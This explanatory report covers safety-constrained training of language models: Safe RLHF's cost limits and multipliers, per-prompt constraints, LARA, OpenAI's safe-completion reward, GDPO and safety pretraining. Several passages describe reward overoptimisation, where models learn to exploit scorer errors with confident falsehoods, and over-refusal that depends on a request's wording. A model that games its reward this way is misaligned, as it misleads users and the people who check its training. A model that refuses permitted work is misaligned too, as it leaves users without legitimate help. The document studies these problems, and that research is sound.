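*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests a related arrangement, in which models learn from synthetic records that a differentially private program generates to resemble the real ones. Of the fairness methods in the benchmark, corrections after training reduced the gaps between groups most consistently across datasets and privacy budgets. Equalized odds correction was stable at every level of privacy, while a variant designed to keep the scores calibrated as well gave the most erratic results.

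## A language model trained to be helpful within a limit on harm: Safe RLHF

A lender can change its yes-or-no decisions by moving a threshold. A language model writes whole replies, so it has no single threshold to move, and developers usually deal with harmful replies during training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its replies under a limit, and used a multiplier to enforce the limit.

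### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. It usually has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on examples of good replies. The result is the starting model.
2. Show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. Train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts their choices.
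3. Have the language model write new replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The reward model learns scores that fit this formula:

P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A lead of three points raises this to 95%. The third step also penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' replies to measure how far it has moved. Without the penalty, training can lead the model to produce odd text that happens to score highly.

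Using a single score for everything people care about causes problems when helpfulness and safety conflict. Dai and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. One reply is a refusal with a warning about the legal risks, and the other is a complete, well-organised answer. The second is both more helpful and more harmful. Anyone asked to choose the better reply must decide how much each quality matters, and people will weigh them differently.

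### Separate labels, separate models

Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the replies to each prompt once for each quality. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. These gains are modest, but researchers who checked a tenth of the labels also approved at least 90% of the separate labels and less than 80% of the combined labels.

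The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learned from the harm rankings and the safe or unsafe labels, and gives more harmful replies higher scores. It needs the labels because rankings determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would predict exactly the same rankings, so a limit of zero would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues gave zero a meaning by adding a term to the cost model's loss for each reply:

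−log(1 / (1 + e^(−s × cost))), where s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a safe one

A harmful reply with a cost of 3 adds 0.05 to the loss, but one with a cost of −3 adds 3.05. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. The rankings still matter because they show which of two harmful replies is worse. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less.

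### From every reply to the average reply

Dai and colleagues started from a strict requirement, that no reply to any prompt should have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee something about every possible reply, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise average reward subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger d requires a lower average cost. As in the Mila experiments, the program adjusts a multiplier λ on the cost throughout training.

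The researchers applied this method to Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of following instructions. They trained it in three rounds, each with new replies, labels, and reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies, and added those prompts to the training data.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also compared the two models' replies directly, and Dai and colleagues used these comparisons to calculate Elo ratings. The final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

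Alpaca-7B is far weaker than today's models, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also reflect three rounds of fresh labels and attacks, not just the multiplier. A separate experiment better isolated the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on reward − ν × cost, with seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare their replies with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

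A better fixed weight might have closed that gap. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, analyse the same problem for an ideal model that can give any probability to any reply. The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes this problem convex, so some fixed weight gives the same answer as the constraint, provided some model can keep harm strictly below the limit. Real networks are less flexible, but the result suggests that this problem is more like the bowl in the Mila section than the cosine. The multiplier's main advantage would then be that it finds the weight in one run, whereas Dai and colleagues tried seven weights without finding it.

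### When the last model misses the limit

The multiplier can also make training oscillate. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has only two possible replies. The risky reply has a reward of 1 and the cautious one a reward of 0, and the limit allows the risky reply at most 30% of the time. The starting model already gives the risky reply 30% of the time, which is the best rate the limit allows. When λ is 1, the two replies have equal scores once the cost is included, so training leaves the model unchanged.

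If the share of risky replies drifts above the 30% limit, λ rises above 1. λ is still too high when the share returns to 30%, so the share falls below the limit, just as x overshot in the cosine problem. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, which used large steps, the ordinary method never settled.

Guarantees for ordinary multipliers often cover only the average over a whole training run. If the share of risky replies alternated between 10% and 50%, the average would meet the limit exactly. But a company releases one model, usually the last, and that model might give the risky reply half the time.

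Li and colleagues use optimistic updates, which adjust the model and the multiplier according to a prediction of the next step. In their language-model experiment, they replaced the current violation in the multiplier's update with

2 × current violation − previous violation

If the violation has just fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, the update uses 0.1, the value it would reach if it fell by the same amount again. The multiplier therefore stops rising sooner. Over a whole run, these updates add up to the PI controller from the Mila experiments, except that here it sets the logarithm of λ. Li and colleagues prove that the last model approaches the right answer in the ideal case and gets close to it with a real network, where the remaining error depends on how accurately the program can estimate each update.

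They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with about 27,000 training prompts and the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version met the limit and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version was less safe. The optimistic version also had better reward and cost scores on test prompts. However, these scores came from the same two models that guided training, and the experiment does not show how often training oscillates at normal step sizes. A developer could also save several models during a run and release one that meets the limit, as Rivas and Frank did with their income classifiers.

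*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring every model used during training to meet the limits. This would matter to a company that trains on conversations with real users, because earlier models could harm those users long before training ends.

### Serious harm behind a good average

A model can meet its limit and still do serious harm on some prompts, because the limit applies to the average cost. If nine replies have a cost of −2 and the tenth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Everywhere Learning* that the problem gets worse with several limits. Suppose a model's replies to medical questions have a toxicity cost of −3 and a privacy cost of 1, and its replies to programming questions have a toxicity cost of 1 and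 a privacy cost of −3. With equal numbers of each, both averages are −1, which satisfies limits of zero, yet every reply exceeds one of the two limits.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a limit for each prompt instead. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that was helpful but unsafe, and trained it to stay as close as possible to its original replies on harmless prompts. The probability of a refusal had to be above a set level on every harmful prompt and below a set level on every harmless one. Each training prompt had its own multiplier, so training gave the most weight to prompts where the model still broke the limit. They used an augmented Lagrangian and trained directly on example replies, without reinforcement learning or a reward model.

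The next table shows the results on new data. The second column is the average violation among the worst 5% of prompts, and the third shows how far the model moved from its original replies. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Training | Worst 5% of violations | Distance from original replies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Limit on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Limit on each prompt | 0.09 | 0.19 |

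The model with a limit on harm for each prompt refused every harmful prompt in one test set, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, fell by 5%. With a limit on average harm, which is less strict, reaching the same refusal rate lowered the win rate by 9%. Hounie and colleagues explain that the average limit uses a single multiplier, which has to be large enough for the hardest prompts and is therefore too large for all the others.

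A tighter average limit does not solve the problem either. When Hounie and colleagues tried stricter average limits and heavier fixed penalties in a second task, ranking search results, the worst violations remained about as large as before.

Limits on single prompts are sensitive to bad data. If a harmless prompt is labelled harmful, its multiplier may keep growing as training pushes the model to refuse. Hounie and colleagues therefore allow each limit to be relaxed a little, with a penalty that rises with the square of the relaxation. This also weakens the protection. On a second set of prompts, the strict version gave harmless replies 96% of the time, according to a cost model from Safe RLHF, but the share fell to 77% with a large penalty and 60% with a smaller one.

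A developer also cannot set a multiplier for a prompt that nobody has thought of. Boero and colleagues study when limits on training prompts carry over to new ones. They find that the main difficulty is rare prompts with very large multipliers, because a finite sample may contain few or none of them. They cap the multipliers, which is equivalent to relaxing a small number of limits. Their definition of success allows the limit to fail on a small share of new prompts, so even this approach does not guarantee that every reply will be safe.

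*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) keeps reinforcement learning but considers the whole range of costs instead of the average cost. It compares the new model's costs with the starting model's, percentile by percentile, and requires the improvements to add up to a set amount. The developer can give extra weight to the highest percentiles, which contain the rare, severe harms. The weights matter because the sum ignores percentiles where the new model is worse. With equal weights, a model that lowered costs by 2 in 90% of cases and raised them by 10 in the worst 10% would score 1.8, the same as if the worst cases had not changed. In the study's experiments, the method produced more harmless replies than Safe RLHF, including on an unfamiliar set of prompts, and remained competitive on helpfulness.

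### Choosing the balance after training

Safe RLHF sets the balance between helpfulness and harm during training. If a company later wants a stricter version for schools, it has to train again. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method that Chittepu and colleagues propose in their paper on inference-time alignment, sets the multiplier afterwards and leaves the language model unchanged. In its simplest form, the model writes 20 replies to each prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest value of

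reward − λ × cost

Chittepu and colleagues find λ using the formula for the ideal model. For a given λ, the formula multiplies the starting model's probability of each reply by e^((reward − λ × cost)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β is the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model.

Suppose two replies start out equally likely and β is 1. The first has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the second has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0, the first reply has a probability of 73% and the average cost is 0.46. With λ = 0.5, both replies score 1.5, so they are equally likely and the average cost is zero. With λ = 1, the average cost is −0.46. A developer with a limit of zero would choose λ = 0.5. Raising λ never increases the average cost, so a program can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the search range.

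Chittepu and colleagues did this with 2,000 prompts and 20 replies to each. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier λ | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

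The selected replies met every achievable limit, but λ rose more than tenfold as the limit tightened from −4.25 to −4.50, and no value of λ could meet a limit of −5. LARA can only choose among replies that the model already writes, so meeting such a strict limit would require training the model. The limits have no obvious meaning outside the experiment. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a second model, Qwen, because the two started with different average costs. Neither number corresponds to a stated rate of harmful replies, and both limits apply only to the average cost.

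They then compared LARA with Safe RLHF on 1,024 new prompts, using two kinds of automatic judge. Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness with both. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments on census data, correction after training had matched or beaten the in-training methods, but here it did not match Safe RLHF. LARA did perform about as well as SafeDPO, a simpler way to train for safety. LARA needs no retraining, but the model has to write 20 replies for every answer, which takes more computation.

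The reward and cost models from Safe RLHF rated replies as more harmless and less helpful when λ was higher, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini was mixing the two qualities together, since its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models. This is plausible. But the Safe RLHF models were trained on labels collected in much the same way as the labels behind LARA's own reward and cost models, so both sets of models may make the same mistakes, and human ratings could have settled the question.

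### Why a learned score stops tracking quality

Any learned score contains mistakes. Across the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the reward model identified the more helpful reply in 76% to 78% of test pairs, and the cost model identified the more harmful one in 74% to 76%. Some of the misses reflect disagreement among the people who labeled the pairs, but others are errors, and the language model can learn during training to give replies that score better than they should.

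For example, suppose one reply in 1,000 is a confident falsehood that the reward model scores at 10, while good replies never score above 8. A program that picks the highest-scoring of five replies picks a falsehood about 0.5% of the time. If it picks from 1,000 replies, it does so 63% of the time. Searching through more replies therefore raises the average score of the chosen reply but also makes it more likely to be false. Reinforcement learning can search even harder, because it makes high-scoring replies more common and then searches among them for replies that score higher still.

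Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with a large reward model that stood in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised against them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) summarises the results, saying that the smaller model's score almost always goes up but the large model's score improves only at first. Bigger reward models and more data reduced the problem without removing it. Gao and colleagues add that their experiment leaves out another source of error in real training, because people sometimes choose replies that only appear to be what they want.

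A limit gives some protection on the cost side, because training stops pushing the cost score down once the average is low enough. The reward has no such stopping point. Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) gave it one in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which caps each part of the reward at the point where it stops being useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline, with one learned reward model in place of the several rule-based rewards in the original. It worked as follows:

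1. Train a model to maximise the reward, with no penalty for leaving the starting model, and measure its real quality along the way with a separate, more trusted score.
2. Record the reward at which quality stops improving. Repeat this several times and keep the most cautious value.
3. Train a new model to reach that value while staying close to the starting model, using a multiplier to hold the reward there.

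The method needs a trusted measure of quality to find the cap, but if a developer had one that was reliable and easy to use, they could train on it directly. A cap found for one reward alone may also be wrong when the model trains on several together, because overlapping rewards push the model in the same direction. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists other remedies, such as watching for warning signs and stopping training early.

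Over-optimisation also makes the reward score weaker evidence that the replies are good. A high reward after training may mean that they are, or that the model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. The 2.45% figure for Safe RLHF is more convincing than a low average cost would be, because people judged the replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the finished system with human judgements kept out of training, prompts designed to cause failures, and separate safety tests. If a developer uses any measure to set a cap or choose between models, the final evaluation needs a different measure, because the first has already influenced the result.

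### Effects on properties that nobody scored

Preference training can also change properties that neither the reward model nor the cost model measures. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) took models trained on general-purpose preference data and tested them for toxicity, stereotype bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. They found that this training did not automatically make models more trustworthy and often made them less so.

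The way people compare replies may explain some of this. Someone reading two replies can see which is politer, but usually can't tell whether an e-mail address in one came from the training data. Stereotype bias may become visible only across thousands of replies about different groups, and a false statement can be more persuasive than a true one. Li and colleagues also adapted a method for estimating how much each training example affects each of the five measures. A developer could use these estimates to look for the examples that worsen those measures most and retrain without them.

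## Combining helpfulness and safety rewards in a deployed model: OpenAI's safe-completion training

Safe RLHF limited the average harm in a research model's replies. When training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI instead scored each reply for helpfulness and for safety and multiplied the two scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and compares it with OpenAI's earlier refusal training.

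### From judging the request to judging the reply

Refusal training teaches a model to answer a request in full if it looks acceptable and to decline otherwise. This works well for openly malicious requests, but the decision can depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, two versions of a question about the battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework material from a distance, both asking for the same numbers. o3 worked out the full answer when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began by asking how to light the material.

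Such questions are called dual-use because a fireworks technician and a bomb-maker could both ask them. Safe-completion training focuses on whether the reply would do harm, whoever is asking. When asked the first version of the question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The policy now rules out replies that would make a harmful act materially easier, instead of requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. A model may describe in general terms how car thieves work, but may not give usable instructions. The user's intent still matters when it is clear. Someone who announces a plan to blow up a building should get a polite refusal, even if the information they want is general enough to be allowed otherwise.

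Other researchers have tried to make safe replies more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decisions about when to refuse but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

### Two stages of training

The first stage fine-tunes the model on example replies:

1. Take a safety-related prompt and add the written policy for its category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour.
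2. Have a reasoning model consult the policy and then answer in one of three ways: in full, with general guidance that leaves out the dangerous detail, or with a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.
3. Have a second model, which can also read the policy, discard unsafe answers.
4. Train on the original prompt, the reasoning and the answer, without the policy text, so that the model learns to recall the policy for itself.

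The second stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models, which see the prompt and the final reply but not the reasoning. One gives a safety score s from 0 to 1. A reply that fully complies with the policy gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline or mild violations fall in between. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also from 0 to 1. It counts direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal with safe alternatives. The reward is

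r = h × s

### What multiplication changes

Three invented replies to a risky request show how this differs from an equally weighted average:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blunt refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Partial answer with little risk | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Both rules favour the partial answer here, but the average still gives the dangerous answer half the maximum reward. If helpfulness had more than about 64% of the weight, a weighted sum would rank the dangerous answer first. The product gives the dangerous answer zero reward, however helpful it is. Multiplication also rewards extra helpfulness in proportion to safety. Raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward of a perfectly safe reply but only 0.01 to the reward of one with a safety score of 0.1.

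The table also shows a weakness in the reward, which is no higher for the blunt refusal than for the dangerous answer. If a model tried only those two replies, training would not favor the refusal. Indirect help matters because it raises the refusal's reward. A refusal that explains itself and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.3 for helpfulness and earn a reward of 0.3.

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter summary of the method, calls the safety part a constraint, but it isn't one in the sense used in earlier sections. A fully helpful reply with a borderline violation might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, for a reward of 0.5. A perfectly safe reply with a helpfulness of 0.4 would earn only 0.4, so training would favour the reply with the violation. A constraint requiring a safety score of at least 0.9 would rule that reply out.

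Multiplying the two rewards has one advantage over limiting average harm. In Safe RLHF, nine safe replies could offset one very harmful one. In safe-completion training, a severe violation gets zero reward regardless of the other replies. But the reward never falls below zero, so a reply that could help someone kill thousands of people is penalized no more than a useless one.

### The comparison with refusal training

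Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and changed only the safety training. In the other, they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. These two models differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training.

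The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. A reasoning model labelled each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. Each tested model answered every prompt four times. Automatic graders marked the replies as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than o3 on safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

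The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is due in large part to the rating scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a concrete alternative scores 3. Safe-completion training rewards the model for replacing bare refusals with advice and alternatives, so the rating was bound to rise if the training worked at all.

Human judgements are a better test. Reviewers compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written which reply. The last column leaves out ties.

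| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model's |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers confirmed the gain in helpfulness. They also found modest gains in safety, although they still judged about one in ten of the new models' replies unsafe or borderline unsafe. Replies with the worst safety rating were a third less common in the controlled comparison, and half as common from GPT-5 Thinking as from o3.

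The remaining errors were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This share can fall just because a model makes more mild mistakes, but Yuan and colleagues found that severe harm also became less common across all replies, safe and unsafe, on the main set of prompts.

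### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is good evidence that the newer product handles these kinds of prompts better, but too much else changed between the two models to show that safe-completion training was the reason. The controlled comparison can show the effect of safe-completion training, at least for a model like o4-mini. But it tested the new example replies and the new reward together, against refusal training. Nobody trained a third model on the same examples with a reward that added the helpfulness and safety scores, so the study doesn't show that multiplying them works better. OpenAI also trained only one model of each kind, so it's unclear how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

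The automatic safety grader also applied OpenAI's own content policies, which the model had learned to follow in training. This is a reasonable way to check whether training achieved its aim, but it doesn't test whether the aim was right, which outsiders may want to know. The human reviewers help answer that question. Outsiders can't easily repeat the study because it relies on ChatGPT users' prompts and OpenAI's internal policies.

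OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the models, gives more mixed results. OpenAI used safe-completion training for all the GPT-5 models, including a fast one that replaced GPT-4o. On a set of difficult conversations, the fast model was significantly safer than GPT-4o in two categories of illicit behaviour but significantly less safe on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the sexual exploitation failures and judged them low in severity. OpenAI credits safe-completion training for the improvements. That may well be right, but the same training accompanied the declines, and comparing two different products can't show what caused either.

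### When different totals teach the same lesson

Many developers still add their rewards together. This can cause trouble in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO works roughly as follows:

1. Have the model write a group of replies to the same prompt.
2. Add up the rewards for each reply.
3. Subtract the group's average total from each total and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage.
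4. Make replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, points out that step 3 can erase useful differences. Suppose a group has two replies, each scored on two rewards worth 0 or 1. If the replies' totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.707, and the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. Training then pushes equally hard towards a reply that meets one aim and a reply that meets both.

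Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), carries out step 3 for each reward separately and then adds the results. In the first case, only one reward differs between the replies, so the advantages are still −0.707 and 0.707. In the second case, both differ, so the advantages are −1.414 and 1.414. A final rescaling across the whole batch stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds more rewards.

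Liu and colleagues also consider three replies whose two rewards add up to 1. The first reward is 1, 1 and 0, and the second is 0, 0 and 1. GRPO gives all three replies an advantage of zero. Under GDPO, the first reward gives advantages of 0.577, 0.577 and −1.155, and the second gives the same numbers with opposite signs. These cancel when the rewards have equal weights, so the paper's claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages is true only of each reward taken separately. The same would happen with a dangerous answer and a blunt refusal that scored (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the developer would have to say which reward matters more before any rescaling could favour one of them.

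### How much GDPO helps

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small models to use software tools, with one reward for correct use and one for the right format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted replies was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The model never learned the format when the researchers tried a simpler remedy, skipping the division by the standard deviation.

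They also trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) and tested each model on five sets of problems. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four.

The next table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems. In the last two rows, a reply earned the reward for length only if its answer was also correct.

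| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With ordinary rewards, both methods made the model less accurate, because short answers are easier to learn than correct ones and the model learned to be brief first. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better, and with GDPO the model ended up more accurate than the original.

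A conditional reward is the product of the two scores when both are 0 or 1. A short wrong answer gets no reward for being short, just as a helpful but dangerous reply gets no reward under OpenAI's rule. But Liu and colleagues also rewarded correctness separately, so a long correct answer still got some reward.

Liu and colleagues mention safety as one reason to train with several rewards, but none of their experiments includes it. Their method, GDPO, may suit graded safety scores less well than yes-or-no ones, because rescaling each reward can magnify tiny differences. Suppose two replies score 0.2 and 0.8 for helpfulness, and 1.00 and 0.98 for safety. GDPO rescales both differences to the same size, and because they favour opposite replies, they cancel and neither reply has an advantage. Adding the scores before rescaling would favour the second reply, which is far more helpful and almost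 as safe. A developer who knew about the problem could round the safety scores or lower their weight.

Other researchers have begun to use GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that answers questions with a search engine. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes GDPO as a remedy for the same loss of information.

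### What developers disclose in 2026

The 2025 paper gives the reward formula and the instructions for several of its graders, which is unusually open for a study of a commercial model. But the formula covers only part of GPT-5's training. According to the system card, OpenAI also scored replies for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and used that score as a reward signal. The card doesn't explain how this score was combined with the other rewards.

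OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training in more general terms. Its sections on training data and on teaching values say that the model learns from varied examples of how OpenAI's principles apply, but give no reward formula. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions improvements to grading during reinforcement learning but doesn't describe them.

One chart in the Astra card plots how often each model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both. But the two measurements come from different requests, and the card's main safety measure, the "safe completion rate", checks only that the reply and any actions are allowed, so a blunt refusal would pass. The chart therefore doesn't show whether Astra's safe replies to risky requests are also useful, which was the goal of safe-completion training.

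Astra's training also still involves judging the request. OpenAI trained it to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This seems reasonable given Astra's hacking ability, but it means the same question can again get different answers depending on who asks.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page on model training. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports separate results for harmless replies to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests. Yuan and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic method, used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that preferred replies that both followed the policy and were more helpful. They see it as balancing helpfulness and safety without calculating a combined score.

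Separate results can reveal a problem that a single combined score would hide. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of refusing harmless requests but some worse replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of these problems by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own app) and said it was working on fixing them in training for later models.

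## Safety and privacy built in from pretraining

Safe RLHF and safe-completion training both start with a pretrained model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's development, in which the model learns to predict the next token in at least hundreds of billions of tokens of text. If that text contains insults and home addresses, the model learns to produce them, and later training has to suppress them.

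Two projects from 2025 moved a trustworthiness objective into pretraining. Safety Pretraining, led from Carnegie Mellon University, aimed to produce a model that complies with fewer harmful requests. Google trained VaultGemma to limit how much any single passage of training text could affect it. Each project targeted one main property. Both teams also measured general ability, but neither traded off several trustworthiness objectives during training.

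### The experiment of 2023

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this early and on a small scale in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, pretraining models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. They trained each model for one of three objectives: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information or following a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text, and the researchers compared five ways of using the ratings.

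Conditional training worked best overall. It puts a "good" marker before each well-rated sentence and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trains the model on all the text as usual. Users start each request with the good marker. The model still learns from offensive text, but learns to associate it with the bad marker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the text the model generated fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Deleting badly rated documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it damaged general ability more than any other method.

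Korbak and colleagues also gave some models ordinary pretraining first and used the ratings only for the last half or last tenth of training. The model trained with ratings throughout produced about 1.3 items of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 when ratings were used for the last half and 2.3 for the last tenth. This favours starting early, but the early model also saw far more rated text, so the experiment can't separate timing from quantity. The same scorers rated both the training text and the results, so the models may have learned to score well with those particular scorers. The late methods did not include reinforcement learning, which the researchers tried and dropped because it did worse.

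### How Safety Pretraining changes the text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, worked with a model of 1.7 billion parameters called SafeLM. It trained on 600 billion tokens, according to its model card, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*. They prepared the text as follows:

1. Two classifiers rate each document for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and the program keeps the higher rating. One is a general language model. The other is a smaller model trained on 10,000 examples that an OpenAI model had rated.
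2. Documents rated 0 stay as they are.
3. A language model rewrites documents rated 1 to 3 so that they explain the harm. For example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism.
4. Documents rated 4 or 5 become dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a refusal with reasons.
5. A language model turns those dialogues into articles, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.
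6. The program scatters a special warning tag through unsafe text, at a rate of 5% of its length.

A search procedure called SafeBeam uses the tag when the finished model generates text. At each step, it considers several possible continuations, discards the half that the model is most likely to follow with the tag, and keeps the most probable of the rest. The method depends on an association that the model learned in pretraining.

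Keeping the higher of two ratings catches more harmful text but also causes more false alarms. Such classifiers can make odd mistakes. One candidate the researchers tested gave a 4 to an article about a student's automatic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

### What each change contributed

Maini and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Right after pretraining, it was 44% for an ordinary model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Both models then had the usual instruction training, which included examples of refusals. This reduced attack success to nearly zero in both, so at that point a developer would have seen no benefit from the safety pretraining.

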